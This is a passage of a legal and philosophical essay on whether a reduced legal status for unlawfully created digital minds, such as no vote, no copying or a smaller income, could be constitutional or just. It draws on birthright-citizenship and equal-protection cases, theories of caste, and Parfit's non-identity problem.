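In January 2025, President Donald Trump issued an executive order denying citizenship to children born in the United States to mothers who were in the country unlawfully or temporarily, unless the father was a citizen or lawful permanent resident. On 30 June 2026, in *Trump v. Barbara*, five Supreme Court justices held that the order violated the Constitution.

Four justices disagreed with the majority about the Constitution, but one of them, Brett Kavanaugh, still voted against the order because he thought it violated a statute, which Congress could change (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Barbara*, 2026). The law professor Amanda Tyler therefore counts the vote as six to three on the statute and five to four on the Constitution (*Once More the Supreme Court Upholds Birthright Citizenship*, 2026).

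The second count may make the decision look more fragile than it is. Just Security's *Counting the Votes in the Supreme Court's Birthright Citizenship Decision* argues that Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, who dissented, used a test that most children of unlawful immigrants would pass, because their parents have made permanent homes in the country. Tyler reads Thomas's test as requiring the parents to be there lawfully. Gorsuch wrote separately that he had doubts about that requirement.

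Chief Justice John Roberts's majority opinion traces the American rule to English common law, under which nearly everyone born in the king's territory was his subject from birth. One of his examples is the Roma, whom English law ordered to leave the country and threatened with prison or even death if they stayed. Their children born in England were still subjects like any others.

The example is not an endorsement of the argument from responsibility, though it sounds like one. England at that time also stopped the grandchildren of traitors from inheriting farms, so its law had no general rule in favour of innocent descendants. The majority relied on the Citizenship Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, which gives citizenship to everyone born or naturalised in the country and "subject to the jurisdiction thereof". Roberts noted that the clause does not contain words such as "mother", "father"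 and "lawful". His opinion cites neither *Weber* nor *Plyler*. The children won because of where they were born, without having to show that they were blameless.

A digital mind could rely on this decision only if courts agreed that it had been "born". It is not obvious that starting a program on a server in Texas counts as a birth, and nobody could have considered the question in 1868. If courts decided that it does count, an unlawful origin would presumably not affect the mind's citizenship, just as the parents' immigration status did not affect their children's in *Barbara*. Otherwise, a digital mind could become a citizen only if Congress naturalised it.

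That second possibility may give the government its safest way to impose a reduced status. Congress has wide power to decide whom to naturalise, and it could offer citizenship only to minds whose creators had a permit. The others would have much the same status as resident foreigners. The argument from responsibility would still apply morally, but the courts might not enforce it.

Justice Samuel Alito objected in his dissent that the majority's rule "preserves a powerful incentive to enter or remain in this country illegally". This objection matters even more for digital minds than for people. Alito agreed that the children "are not responsible for their parents' violation of our immigration laws", and thought that those who had grown up in the country had a strong moral claim to stay, but he wanted Congress to deal with that claim.

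A woman who crosses a border to have a child takes risks and waits months, and her child, though a citizen, cannot vote for eighteen years. If unlawful copies became citizens as soon as they ran, a faction could gain adult voters within hours. The majority did not need to decide how much weight to give such an incentive, because it thought the text and history were clear. A legislature writing the first law on digital citizenship would have no such text to rely on and would have to consider the incentive.

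### What losing the vote would mean

In *Plyler* the Court considered how serious the loss was, so a restriction on voting might fail where a milder restriction survived. The Constitution does not expressly guarantee anyone a vote, but if a state holds an election, citizens have a fundamental right to take part on equal terms, because people use their votes to protect their other rights. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote in *Plyler* that the state relegates those it denies the vote to "second-class status", though he specified that he meant citizens.

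*Kramer v. Union Free School District* (1969) shows how strict the test is. New York let residents of some districts vote in school elections only if they owned or leased taxable property there, or had children in the public schools. Morris Kramer, a bachelor who lived with his parents, could not vote. The state said it wanted to limit the vote to people with a direct interest in the schools. The Supreme Court struck the law down because it fitted that aim badly. The law excluded many people who cared about the schools and paid for them indirectly, and it included others who had little interest in them.

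Keeping one faction from manufacturing a majority is surely a compelling interest, so the argument would be about how well a voting restriction serves that interest. A lifelong ban on every unlawfully created mind serves it badly. The ban would cover a single extra mind that a firm made by mistake and a stolen copy that votes against the thief, but not 300,000 copies that a movement made lawfully by buying permits. A ban that applied only above some number of copies, and only for an election or two, would have a much better chance of being upheld.

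States can take the vote away from people convicted of serious crimes. In *Richardson v. Ramirez* (1974), the Court upheld California's refusal to let people with felony convictions vote even after they had finished their sentences and parole. It relied on another part of the Fourteenth Amendment, which reduces a state's seats in Congress if it denies men the vote, but makes an exception for "participation in rebellion, or other crime". The crime has to be the voter's own, so a state can't rely on the case to deny the vote to an innocent copy.

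It does, however, suggest a way to act against the guilty. If copying in breach of a quota were a felony, a state could disfranchise the people who did it. Suppose 300,000 members of a faction each made one unlawful copy. If all of them lost their votes and all the copies could vote, the faction would have the same number of votes as before. The state would have to convict 300,000 people, and the method would hardly help if one rich person had made all the copies. But it would put the burden on the people responsible.

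### What losing the right to copy would mean

The leading American case on reproduction is *Skinner v. Oklahoma*, from 1942. An Oklahoma law allowed the state to sterilise people convicted three times of certain felonies. Jack Skinner had one conviction for stealing chickens and two for armed robbery. The law exempted embezzlers, even if they had taken far more than the chickens were worth. The Supreme Court ruled for Skinner under the Equal Protection Clause and called marriage and procreation "one of the basic civil rights of man".

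An unlawfully created mind has a better claim than Skinner in one respect, because he had committed his crimes himself. Oklahoma also had a bad theory that criminal tendencies were hereditary. No such theory could apply to an unlawful origin, because a mind that a firm made without a permit has no trait that a lawful mind of the same kind lacks.

The comparison with sterilisation is weaker in other respects. Sterilisation was surgical and permanent, whereas a legislature could lift a ban on copying at any time. Copying also differs from having a baby, for example by producing a second adult worker within a day. A court might well decide that copying is a new sort of activity, closer to running a business than to starting a family, and require only an ordinary justification for restricting it.

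A state might not need much of a reason to bar unlawfully created minds from copying themselves if lawful minds also had to compete for scarce copying permits. But if lawful minds could copy themselves freely, a lifelong ban on copying by unlawfully created minds with the same abilities and wishes would be the kind of distinction *Skinner* condemned.

### What losing a share of common resources would mean

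The ban on bills of attainder gives the government more room to withhold money than to withhold a vote. Equal protection law gives it less room to withhold money when the person who loses it is innocent. *Weber* and *Trimble* were both about money, and the children won both cases. In *Plyler* the Court said that saving resources could not by itself justify how a state divided them, because any exclusion would save something.

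It is less clear whether *Plyler* protects a claim to a basic income. The majority distinguished education from other forms of social welfare, and Burger took this to mean that states need not pay welfare to unlawful immigrants. But Powell, whose vote the majority needed, wrote in a footnote that denying children welfare available to all other children who qualified would also penalise them for their parents' status. If Powell was right, a state could not exclude an unlawfully created mind from a fund that supported lawfully created ones.

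A state might try to avoid the problem by saying that such minds are not legally resident and that only residents can claim. Texas made a similar argument, and the Court replied that a state could not get around the Equal Protection Clause "merely by defining a disfavored group as nonresident".

Congress might have more freedom than a state. The majority said states could sometimes follow a uniform federal rule about unlawful immigrants, because Congress controls immigration and foreign relations. But a copying quota for firms in Ohio has little to do with foreign relations. Unless courts treated new minds as a kind of immigrant, Congress would have to defend a lower payment on ordinary grounds.

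### Whether limiting a copy's vote is different

The cases about children may not extend to copies, because a copy made the week before an election could vote straight away and would probably vote as its maker did. A human child cannot vote until it is eighteen, and by then it may have quite different politics from its parents.

This means withholding a copy's vote could prevent a harm directly, even if nobody in the faction knew about the limit. Louisiana's compensation rule, by contrast, could protect marriage only if couples heard about it and changed their behaviour. A defender of reduced status can therefore accept that a state may not burden the innocent in order to influence the guilty, and reply that the limit has a different purpose. Similarly, governments sometimes quarantine people who have caught a dangerous disease. The justification is the danger these people pose, so it doesn't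 depend on their having done anything wrong.

*Plyler* gives this reply some support. Texas argued that its law would discourage immigrants and that the children were a strain on its schools. The Court looked at the evidence and found that Texas had not proved the strain, or shown why these children in particular should bear the burden of relieving it. But it did not say that the argument about strain could never succeed, and a state with 300,000 new voters might have much better evidence.

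But a vote is not much like an infection, because a copy that votes for lower taxes is doing what every other voter does. Its vote is a harm only if one has already decided that it should not count. The Supreme Court dealt with a similar fear in *Carrington v. Rash* (1965). Texas barred soldiers who had moved there during their military service from voting in the state, partly because the votes from a large base might swamp those of a small town. The Court held that a state may not bar part of the population from voting "because of the way they may vote".

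The state could answer that it objects to anyone choosing the electorate by manufacturing voters, whichever side does it and whatever opinions the copies hold. No political party had created the soldiers in Texas. This distinction seems fair and probably justifies some limit on the votes of mass-produced minds.

The limit is harder to justify if it applies only to unlawful copies, because lawful copies would vote just as reliably for their maker. In *Plyler* the Court noted that undocumented children were hardly different from lawfully resident immigrant children in what they needed at school or cost to teach, so Texas had difficulty explaining why it had singled them out. The best explanation for singling out unlawful copies is that nobody checked how many there were or when they would start running. The authority that issues permits can spread out lawful copies so that they don't overwhelm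 any election. An unlawful origin is therefore a sign of danger for a while, though not because of anything about the mind itself.

That reason gets weaker with time. Doctors end a quarantine when the patient is no longer infectious, and after some years many of the copies will have changed their politics. The state could still argue that the ban must be lifelong, because creators who knew it would end might start earlier and wait. But the ban would then burden minds that no longer threatened anybody in order to deter other creators, and *Weber* ruled out using innocent people in that way.

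## When a lower status becomes a caste

In the cases about children, courts ask whether one rule is fair to the child it burdens. But a legislature could have a respectable reason for each of several rules and still end up with a population that can't vote, can't have descendants and has less money than everyone else. The principle against caste is about that population's overall position.

### From Harlan to Sunstein

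An 1890 Louisiana law required railways to carry white and black passengers in separate coaches or behind partitions. On paper it treated the races alike, because neither could sit with the other, and the Supreme Court upheld it as a reasonable regulation in *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896). The only dissenter, Justice John Marshall Harlan, wrote that in the eye of the law the country had no "superior, dominant, ruling class of citizens", and added, "There is no caste here." He objected to the law itself ranking people, but did not mean that they were equal in other ways. In the same passage, he described white people as dominant in wealth, education and power, and he expected them to remain so.

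Owen Fiss, a law professor at Yale, made the idea a rule for courts in a 1976 article on groups and equal protection. According to *Second Redemption, Third Reconstruction*, his "group disadvantaging principle" would prohibit laws that harm the status of disadvantaged groups. Cass Sunstein, another law professor, has proposed a more specific "anticaste principle", which would bar legal and social practices from turning a highly visible but morally irrelevant difference into systemic disadvantage, unless society has a very good reason.

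A rule against irrational classification is much weaker than the anti-caste principle. In *Affirmative Action, Caste, and Cultural Comparisons*, Sunstein points out that every law classifies, and argues that the Constitution's idea of equality is better understood as a ban on second-class citizenship. A city that gave free parking only to people whose surnames begin with A to M would be classifying irrationally, but it would not make everyone else a caste. A law can also have a sensible purpose and still create a caste. Reduced status for unlawfully created minds has two sensible purposes, deterrence and containment, so it would probably pass a test that required only a rational connection. The anti-caste principle also concerns the position in which the law leaves these minds.

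Fiss later applied his view to American laws that deny immigrants welfare, schooling and jobs. Boston Review published replies. One agreed that such laws are unconstitutional because they tend to push people into "pariah or near-pariah status". Another objected that Fiss first had to explain why people outside the community are entitled to equal treatment, particularly if they can become full members fairly easily. The objection about outsiders has less force here, because an unlawfully created mind has the same moral status as a lawful one and may spend its whole existence under the same government. The point about becoming full members is useful, because a lower status is easier to accept if people can leave it.

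Unlawfully created minds also may not be a group at all. A stolen emulation and a firm's hundred-and-first accountant might share only the lack of a permit. Campos's *Subordination and the Fortuity of Our Circumstances* avoids this problem by locating the harm of subordination in a person's position in society, without requiring membership of a group. On this view even a single mind could be subordinated, though "caste" would be an odd word for its position.

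### Jackson's "anticaste" reading and its critics

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson used Harlan's word in 2026, when the Supreme Court upheld birthright citizenship in *Trump v. Barbara*. Her concurrence calls the constitutional amendments that followed the Civil War "an anticaste, antisubordination reset for the Nation".

Part of Jackson's evidence is that Senator Lyman Trumbull changed the wording of a bill in 1866. His first version would have declared people "of African descent" born in the United States to be citizens. The next day he replaced it with a version that covered all persons born there and not subject to a foreign power. Senators who disliked Chinese immigrants and the Roma complained that those groups' children would become citizens too, and the bill's supporters agreed that they would. Jackson concludes that Congress deliberately protected groups other than the one it was mainly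 worried about. If she is right, it doesn't matter much that nobody in 1866 was thinking about digital minds.

Jackson's concurrence does not bind other courts, and its scope is uncertain. Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined the passage about the reset, but Jackson wrote only for herself when she described the Fourteenth Amendment's core principle as a refusal to tolerate "racial caste" and said that the Constitution stands against caste "on all axes and in all manners". Unlawfully created minds are not a race, so the narrower phrase, "racial caste", might not cover them. Jackson also quotes the journalist Isabel Wilkerson, who defines caste as a fixed ranking based on ancestry and often on immutable traits that would otherwise be neutral. An unlawful origin is such a trait, because it cannot be changed and would make no difference to anybody if the law ignored it.

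Jackson criticises Harlan as well. Harlan's dissent in *Plessy* described the Chinese as a race so different that the law did not allow them to become citizens, and he seems to have had no objection to that law. His famous sentences are about classes "among citizens", so a legislature that refused to naturalise unlawfully created minds could claim to be following him.

In *Jackson vs. Thomas*, Mendenhall (2026) argues that "caste" has no place in American constitutional law. In its original sense, the word refers to a hereditary order in India, supported by religion and rules of ritual purity, whose members marry among themselves. Mendenhall thinks that even American slavery was not a caste system in this sense, and that Jackson has borrowed a metaphor from late twentieth-century social theory. According to Mendenhall, "[n]obody in the 39th Congress" was thinking in such terms.

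The historical claim goes too far. Shadowen, Tulante and Alpern report in *No Distinctions except Those Which Merit Originates* (2009) that Abraham Lincoln and other Republicans accused southern aristocrats of restoring principles of "classification, caste and legitimacy". Harlan had used "caste" in a judicial opinion by 1896. But Mendenhall is right that the word does not decide cases. Jackson says the question is always whether the affected person or group enjoys "equal dignity", which leaves almost everything for a judge to work out.

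Limiting caste to formal legal distinctions between people, and so excluding poverty and private prejudice, would make the idea more precise and remove most of the modern disputes about the word. It would not help a defender of reduced status, because that status is a formal distinction created by statute.

Shadowen and colleagues rely on a narrower principle, that the law may not distinguish between people by heredity or lineage. They find it in the Constitution's bans on titles of nobility and corruption of blood, and in the debates of the Congress that drafted the Fourteenth Amendment. They argue against the preference that American universities give to the children of former students, because it depends on who an applicant's parents are and what the parents have done. Reduced status similarly depends on whether a mind's creator had a permit. But courts might not accept the argument. Justice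 Clarence Thomas wrote in 2003 that the Equal Protection Clause does not prohibit these preferences, and commentators have mostly assumed the same.

The disagreement in *Barbara* also suggests which defences of reduced status should cause most concern. Verfassungsblog's *(De)Valuing Citizenship* (2026) argues that the dissenting justices valued citizenship partly because it is exclusive, while the majority valued it for giving people a voice in the community where they were born. A legislator might oppose votes for 300,000 illegal copies to prevent a particular harm, namely one faction capturing the election. But one who thinks those votes would make everyone else's citizenship less valuable wants somebody to be left out, and would presumably still want this after the danger to elections had passed.

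### Bans written for caste itself

Article 15 of India's constitution forbids the state to discriminate against any citizen only because of religion, race, caste, sex or place of birth. It also protects citizens' access to shops, restaurants, wells and roads, which upper-caste Indians had often denied to others. But it lets the state give extra help to historically disadvantaged castes. Article 17 abolishes "untouchability", forbids its practice in any form and makes it an offence to enforce any disability arising from it.

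Articles 15 and 17 of the Indian Constitution would be hard to apply to a digital mind. "Caste" in Article 15 means the groups that already existed in Indian society, and an unlawfully created mind does not belong to one. "Place of birth" concerns where someone was born, not whether their maker had a licence. Article 17 is a more useful model because it covers private conduct as well as the state's. If companies that rent out computing space refused to deal with unlawfully created minds, a rule of this type would apply to them, whereas the Fourteenth Amendment generally restrains only governments.

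The international rule is broader. The United Nations treaty against racial discrimination covers distinctions based on "descent", which a 2002 recommendation by the committee that monitors the treaty interprets to include caste and "analogous systems of inherited status". The recommendation lists signs by which governments can recognise the people affected. These include little or no ability to change their inherited status, restrictions on marrying outside their community, segregation in housing, schools and public places, inability to leave degrading jobs, debt bondage, and being spoken of as polluting.

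The recommendation is not binding, and India has disputed that "descent" in the treaty includes caste. The treaty also exempts distinctions between citizens and non-citizens, which might exclude most digital minds from its protection. Still, the list describes how caste works without depending on a particular religion or country, which addresses part of Mendenhall's complaint.

A first generation of unlawfully created minds does not quite fit the committee's account of caste. A serf's child was a serf because a parent was one, but an unlawfully created mind may have been made by a rich firm or a citizen with full rights, so its low status is not inherited. Its copies would inherit that status if the law extended the restriction to them.

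Under the cases on bills of attainder, a state would be safer if it let a mind regain its vote by paying its creator's overdue bond in instalments. But the list also casts doubt on this option, because working for years without a vote to pay off a debt one never agreed to is uncomfortably close to debt bondage.

### Serfs and bankrupts

The philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2009) distinguishes two sorts of legal status in his Tanner Lectures on dignity. A "condition-status" comes from a situation that anyone might be in, such as being a child, a soldier, a foreigner, a felon or a bankrupt. It may be very burdensome, but it implies nothing about what kind of person someone is. A "sortal-status" classifies people by kind. Waldron's examples include slavery, villeinage (the English form of serfdom) and the racial categories of apartheid South Africa. In law, a sortal-status is permanent, whatever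 the person does and whatever happens to them.

Waldron believes that modern law has largely abandoned sortal-statuses for human beings by giving nearly everyone the high rank that once belonged to a few. In 1606 the Countess of Rutland was arrested in her coach in London over a debt of a thousand pounds. The court of Star Chamber punished the creditor and the officers because the law did not allow anyone to arrest a countess for debt. Now nobody can be imprisoned for an ordinary debt, so everyone has a protection that once came with a countess's rank.

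Reduced status is arguably a condition. The legislature need not believe that unlawfully created minds are a different kind of being, and under the Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination it should not. The status results from the creator's breach, which could have happened in the making of any digital mind. Foreigners are in a similar position, since they did not choose where they were born.

A lawfully created mind may go bankrupt or commit a felony, but it can never become unlawfully created. Voters who write a bankruptcy law have some reason to make it humane, because they might need it themselves. They don't have that reason when they write the law on unlawful minds, because they know it will never apply to them.

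Most condition-statuses can also end. Children grow up, courts discharge bankrupts and many foreigners can apply for citizenship. A felon may have a lifelong legal disability, but it follows from something the felon did. A lifelong restriction on an unlawfully created mind begins when the mind is created and does not depend on its conduct. In practice that is a sortal-status, even if the legislature sincerely denies that it believes in different kinds of mind. If the mind had an achievable way to end the restriction, its status would be much more like a foreigner's.

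Waldron claims that there is only one kind of person, but he is writing about human beings and allows that companies may be of different kinds. One could therefore argue that digital minds are a separate kind and need a separate status. That argument could justify different rules for humans and digital minds. It could not justify different rules for the hundredth mind in a firm's computers and an unlawfully created hundred-and-first, because those two are of the same kind on any view.

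Waldron also argues, against the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin, that a status is more than a convenient label for a list of rights and duties. He says a status groups legal rules around a continuing public concern, so lawmakers may later find reasons to add more rules to it. That is a risk even with the mildest version of the proposal. Once the law has a register of unlawfully created minds and a recognised reason for treating them differently, a legislature that began with a voting restriction could easily add other restrictions.

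### A test with five features

Between them, Sunstein, Waldron and the UN committee identify five features that help to distinguish a caste from an ordinary legal disadvantage. The status is fixed at birth, passes to descendants, affects many areas of life, is publicly marked, and is hard to leave. No court has adopted this list, but it can be used to compare versions of the proposal without arguing over the word "caste."

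The table applies it to a serf, a bankrupt and several versions of reduced status. Each restriction on a digital mind is assumed to last for life and, except in the last row, to apply only to the mind made unlawfully.

| Status | Fixed at birth | Inherited | Many areas of life | Publicly marked | Hard to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serf | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bankrupt | No | No | Partly | Yes | No |
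| No vote | Yes | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| No copying | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Smaller income | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| All three | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No vote and smaller income, passed to copies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some of these scores are debatable. Losing the vote directly affects only politics, but politics affects everything else. A copying ban also limits how a mind can earn a living, and a smaller income limits what it can do in general. Each restriction on its own requires some official record, but the record could be confidential, so an electoral office might know that a mind cannot vote without its employer finding out.

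Any one restriction therefore looks more like a serious disability than a caste, though it may still be unjust.

The three restrictions would do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects. Election officials, payment offices and companies that rent out computing would all have to check a mind's origin, so the record could hardly stay confidential. Each restriction would also make the others harder to escape. Minds without votes could not easily get the copying ban repealed, especially if they had too little money to pay for lobbyists or lawyers.

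The table counts features but does not measure how bad they are. A serf owed labour to a lord and could not leave the land without permission, whereas a digital mind with all three restrictions could still choose its employer, sue, speak and own property. Waldron describes societies in which members of the lowest class could not go to court without a protector and could give evidence only under torture, and nothing in the proposal resembles that.

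Sunstein's exception for a very good reason might cover a temporary limit on the votes of a large number of copies. It would be much harder to justify depriving the same innocent minds of the vote, the right to copy and part of their income for life.

### When copies inherit the status

The inherited version scores the same as serfdom on all five features. Inheritance matters because it can turn a small restricted group into a majority. Suppose a breach produces 1,000 minds, and the law denies them a vote but lets each make one copy a year, with every copy inheriting the restriction. After ten doublings there are 1,024,000 of them. If the country has 1,000,000 full citizens, just over half of its population has the lower status.

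Only the first 1,000 of these minds were created unlawfully, and the other 1,023,000 are lawful copies. So for each mind whose creator broke a rule, the status of 1,023 others depends only on ancestry.

The calculation assumes that the number of full citizens stays the same. If they were all digital minds and copied themselves at the same rate as the lower group, there would be more than a billion of them after ten years, and the lower group would still be about one in a thousand. The lower group becomes a majority only if most full citizens are human or if lawful minds copy themselves less often, though neither would be surprising. But a caste does not have to be a majority, and if one-thousandth of a large population permanently had a lower status, that could be many minds.

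If the restriction applied only to the original 1,000 minds, a patient faction could win through later copies. The originals would still be unable to vote, but their 1,023,000 copies would make up 50.6% of the electorate.

A copying ban prevents both results, because the voteless population stays at 1,000. But it takes the right to copy from every one of those minds, and some of them may value that right more than the vote. A legislature that set out only to protect elections could end up imposing two lifelong restrictions. The ban also needs enforcement, and some of the minds might break it, as their creators broke the original rule.

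The difficulty is smaller where every copy needs a permit. If officials have approved a copy and counted it against the quota, they have no obvious reason to treat it as unlawful because an ancestor was created unlawfully.

American slavery relied on inherited status. A 1662 Virginia act made a child enslaved or free according to the mother's condition. Rangel-Medina and Symes, in *Blood, Soil, and Race*, describe it as the first of many such statutes. They argue that tying citizenship to parents' immigration status would also pass legal insecurity from one generation to the next, even though such a rule never mentions race. They expect it to cause inequality within families, exploitation at work, worse health and a greater risk that some children will be stateless.

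Several of these harms have digital counterparts. A stolen copy could be denied the vote while its original had it. Employers who profited from workers with few entitlements would want those workers to make more copies of themselves, and would have a reason to oppose reform. The Virginia rule gave slaveholders an even stronger motive, because they owned the children. An employer would not own the copies, but might still come to depend on them.

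### Whether the limit itself is a stigma

The objection so far has been to what the law does after a breach, but an argument by the law professor Kerry Macintosh would also count against some limits on creation. In *Illegal Beings* (2005), Macintosh opposes laws against human reproductive cloning, partly because of what they would do to clones who are born anyway. Macintosh argues that the common objections to cloning rely on stereotypes about clones and spread them, and that a ban based on those objections conveys that clones are inferior and should not exist.

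The chapter *The Costs of Anticloning Laws Outweigh Their Benefits* compares anticloning laws with former American laws against interracial marriage. Legislatures passed the marriage laws partly to keep mixed-race children from being born, which Macintosh calls "existential segregation". Those laws also stigmatised the children who were born and denied them the legal benefits of legitimacy. The Supreme Court eventually struck them down based on the parents' right to marry. In *Anticloning Laws Violate the Equal Protection Guarantee and Are Unconstitutional*, Macintosh argues that clones and their families can also appeal to equal protection.

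A natural reply is that a ban on making someone is not a judgment on the person made. The law forbids rape, but that does not imply that children conceived by rape are worth less than others. A government could ban cloning because the procedure is dangerous and still welcome any clone who was born. Live Science's *Ban Cloning or Prepare for Consequences* describes a report by Tobin, a human rights researcher, that favoured outlawing reproductive cloning. Tobin still wanted full human rights protection for any clones, along with a public campaign against prejudice towards them. Macintosh disagrees with Tobin about the ban but likewise holds, in an article on the United Nations declaration against cloning, that clones would have every right in the main human rights agreements, however they were born.

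Whether the reply succeeds depends on the reason for the ban. A ban on copying minds because "copies aren't real people" would be an insult to every copy. A quota is less vulnerable to Macintosh's argument, because a law that lets a firm make a hundred minds but no more is clearly not based on contempt for minds of that kind.

A legislature can reply that it objects only to the creator's conduct if the law treats the resulting minds like any others. That reply is much harder to believe if the law also takes away their votes or income, because the minds can then reasonably conclude that the objection extends to them. Laws against interracial marriage gave the children of interracial couples the same reason to think so by treating them as illegitimate.

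## The defence that these minds would otherwise not exist

Unlike the traitor's grandson in Story's example, a firm's hundred-and-first mind would not exist if nobody had broken the law. A defender of reduced status can argue that the mind's life is worth living even with fewer entitlements than other minds have, so reduced status leaves it no worse off than if the firm had obeyed the law and therefore does not wrong it.

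If this defence works, it answers most of the objections to reduced status, because the minds would have nothing to complain about. But it would cover only minds whose lives are worth living. A contented accountant without a vote probably has such a life, but a mind created to do drudgery in misery may not.

### Parfit's problem and Kavka's slave child

The argument draws on the non-identity problem. Parfit (1984) illustrates it in *Reasons and Persons* with a fourteen-year-old girl who decides to have a child. Because she is so young, she gives him a bad start in life. If she had waited several years, a different egg and sperm would have produced a different child, and this boy would not exist. His life is worth living, so her decision was not worse for him, even though we want to tell her that she should have waited for his sake.

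Parfit still thought she should have waited, because she could have given another child a better start. He also considered a community that uses up its resources, leaving people centuries later with a much lower quality of life. If the community had conserved them, different people would have been born, so its choice is worse for nobody. Parfit thought the lower quality of life still counted against the choice, so he rejected the view that whatever is bad must be bad for someone.

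Parfit tested this view with two imaginary medical programmes. One treats pregnant women and so prevents 1,000 children a year from being born with a handicap. The other persuades women to delay conception for two months, so that 1,000 healthy children are born instead of 1,000 different children with the same handicap. Cancelling the first would be worse for particular children, but cancelling the second would not be worse for any child. He judged the two programmes equally worthwhile.

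Someone who uses Parfit's examples to excuse reduced status therefore draws a conclusion he rejected. In *Questioning the Significance of the Non-identity Problem in Applied Ethics*, Lawlor objects to how some writers use the problem to defend particular positions, and suggests that they refer to the non-identity "effect" or "argument" instead. The change of name is useful here because Parfit's problem was to explain why certain choices are wrong even though they are worse for nobody, whereas the defence of reduced status assumes that they are not wrong.

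In 1982 the philosopher Gregory Kavka devised a case closer to reduced status. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes it, a wealthy man pays a couple $50,000 to conceive a child and hand it over at birth as his slave. The child suffers but has a life worth living. Without the contract, the couple would have conceived at a different time, if at all, so this child would almost certainly not exist. Kavka called what they did "outrageous". He explored the idea that parents can act wrongly towards a child by creating a restricted life, even without making the child worse off.

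A few philosophers disagree, including David Boonin, who holds that such choices are not wrong as long as the child's life is better than no life at all. He thinks we react badly to them out of habit, because people who are badly off are usually worse off than they could have been. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy casts doubt on this explanation, since people who have this distinction clearly in mind still think it wrong to use up the resources.

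### When the state makes its choice

The girl and the couple are deciding whether to create someone, whereas the state is deciding how to treat someone who already exists. Suppose that a firm starts its hundred-and-first mind in March without a permit, and in November an election official refuses to register it. The firm had already created the mind, so the official's refusal only deprives it of a vote.

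Parfit calls a decision like the official's a Same People Choice, because the same people will exist whatever the official decides. The non-identity problem does not arise for such choices, so we can ask as usual whether the decision makes anyone worse off. A mind that wants to vote is worse off if the official refuses to register it.

The same distinction applies to Kavka's case. Suppose the child grows up and asks a court to free her, and the wealthy man replies that she would not exist without the contract. That might be a good defence for the couple, if Boonin is right, but it fails for the man because freeing her now would not undo her conception. A state that enforces reduced status is in the same position as the man.

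It makes little difference if the legislature passes the statute before the mind exists. Parfit imagines leaving broken glass in a wood, where it wounds a child a hundred years later. The child did not exist when he left the glass, but he has still harmed the child, who would otherwise have walked through the wood unhurt. A voting ban can harm a future mind in the same way. A thief who copies an emulation for its labour would make the copy even without the ban, so the ban makes the copy worse off.

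The deterrence argument for reduced status weakens this defence. If reduced status is meant to discourage unlawful creation, then every unlawfully created mind exists despite the rule, except those that somebody made because the rule denied them a basic income and so left them willing to work for very little. Those minds may owe their existence to the rule, but a legislature would be unlikely to want to justify the rule by pointing to them.

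The defence's premise is also not always true, because some creators could have made the same mind lawfully. A couple who made a digital child without posting the required bond, for example, could have posted it and had the same child.

The claim is more plausible for a firm that has used up its quota. But the firm could have waited for next year's permits and run the same file then. It is debatable whether that would have been the same mind. Parfit imagines that Kant's mother conceived a month later than she did and that the child, by coincidence, had all of Kant's genes. On one view of identity, this child would still not be Kant, because exact similarity is not identity. Exact similarity is routine for software, however, and Parfit says that the non-identity problem arises from "superficial facts about our reproductive system", which do not apply to digital minds.

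American courts have ruled in ways that fit the distinction between creating someone and treating them badly afterwards. In a "wrongful life" case, a child with a serious genetic disorder sues the medical staff who failed to warn the parents. With proper advice the parents would have had a different child, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most courts have felt forced to reject the claim. Willie Mae Weber's two children would presumably not have existed either if their father had been faithful to his wife, but they won their case in the Supreme Court. Their complaint was about a compensation rule that Louisiana applied to them after they were born, rather than about their conception.

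### If equal status meant fewer minds

A defender can repair the argument by comparing whole policies. If legislators knew that the courts would give every unlawfully created mind equal status, they might enforce the limit on creation much more strictly, by inspecting private computers and imprisoning more creators. Bostrom and Shulman already think that society needs to be able to monitor any hardware that could house a digital mind. If legislators could instead rely on reduced status to limit the harm from breaches, they might tolerate more of them, and more minds would exist. Some minds would then owe their existence to a policy that included their reduced status.

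The point about timing does not fully answer this defence. Once the minds exist, they would be better off with equal status. But if everyone had expected the state to grant it, legislators would have enforced the limit strictly and many of the minds would not exist. These minds benefit from the policy only if people know the state will stick to it.

Even so, the repair applies to only some of the minds. Suppose that strict enforcement with equal status would lead to 1,000 unlawfully created minds, and lax enforcement with reduced status would lead to 10,000. If the 1,000 would exist under either policy, they are worse off under the lax one. Only the other 9,000 would exist because of the lax policy, and officials could not know which minds those were.

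The repair also depends on a prediction about what legislators would do, and they could choose otherwise, for example by enforcing the limit moderately and granting equal status. If they would refuse, that is their own preference. The wealthy man in Kavka's case would never have paid for a free child, but this does not entitle him to keep a slave. Legislators would have a better reason if equal status let 300,000 copies overturn an election, but that reason would not need the claim that the copies should be grateful to exist.

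It is also odd for a legislature to limit the creation of minds and then treat existence as a favour that makes up for their lost rights. If existence does make up for them, the legislature has a reason to allow far more minds with few rights. The result could be a large population of cheap, voteless workers, which is one of the things a limit might be meant to prevent.

Some writers on immigration defend a similar trade. Martin Ruhs, who studies labour migration, argues that rich countries are often more willing to admit low-paid workers if they can restrict some of the workers' rights, and that certain temporary restrictions can therefore be justified. The law professor Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl go further. They point to Gulf states such as Qatar, which admit very large numbers of poor workers on terms that most Western countries would reject. On this view, insisting on equal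 rights for migrants may keep out people who would have gained a lot by coming.

The migrants' gain is easier to establish, because they exist whether or not a country admits them. A builder in Nepal can compare wages at home with wages in Qatar, ask a cousin what the work is like, and turn the job down. If the job is worse than expected, the builder can go home, if the employer and the law allow it. A new mind already has its status by the time it can compare options, and it has no earlier home to return to. Even for guest workers, the philosopher Michael Walzer denied that agreeing to come could justify permanently excluding them from citizenship.

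### Wrongs that leave nobody worse off

Some minds may owe their existence to a policy of reduced status, but the defence also has to assume that nobody can wrong them without making them worse off, and there are good reasons to doubt this. *Children's rights and the non-identity problem* (Magnusson 2019) retells a case from the philosopher James Woodward. An airline refuses to sell Smith a ticket because he is black, and the plane then crashes, killing everyone on board. The refusal saved Smith's life, but it still wronged him.

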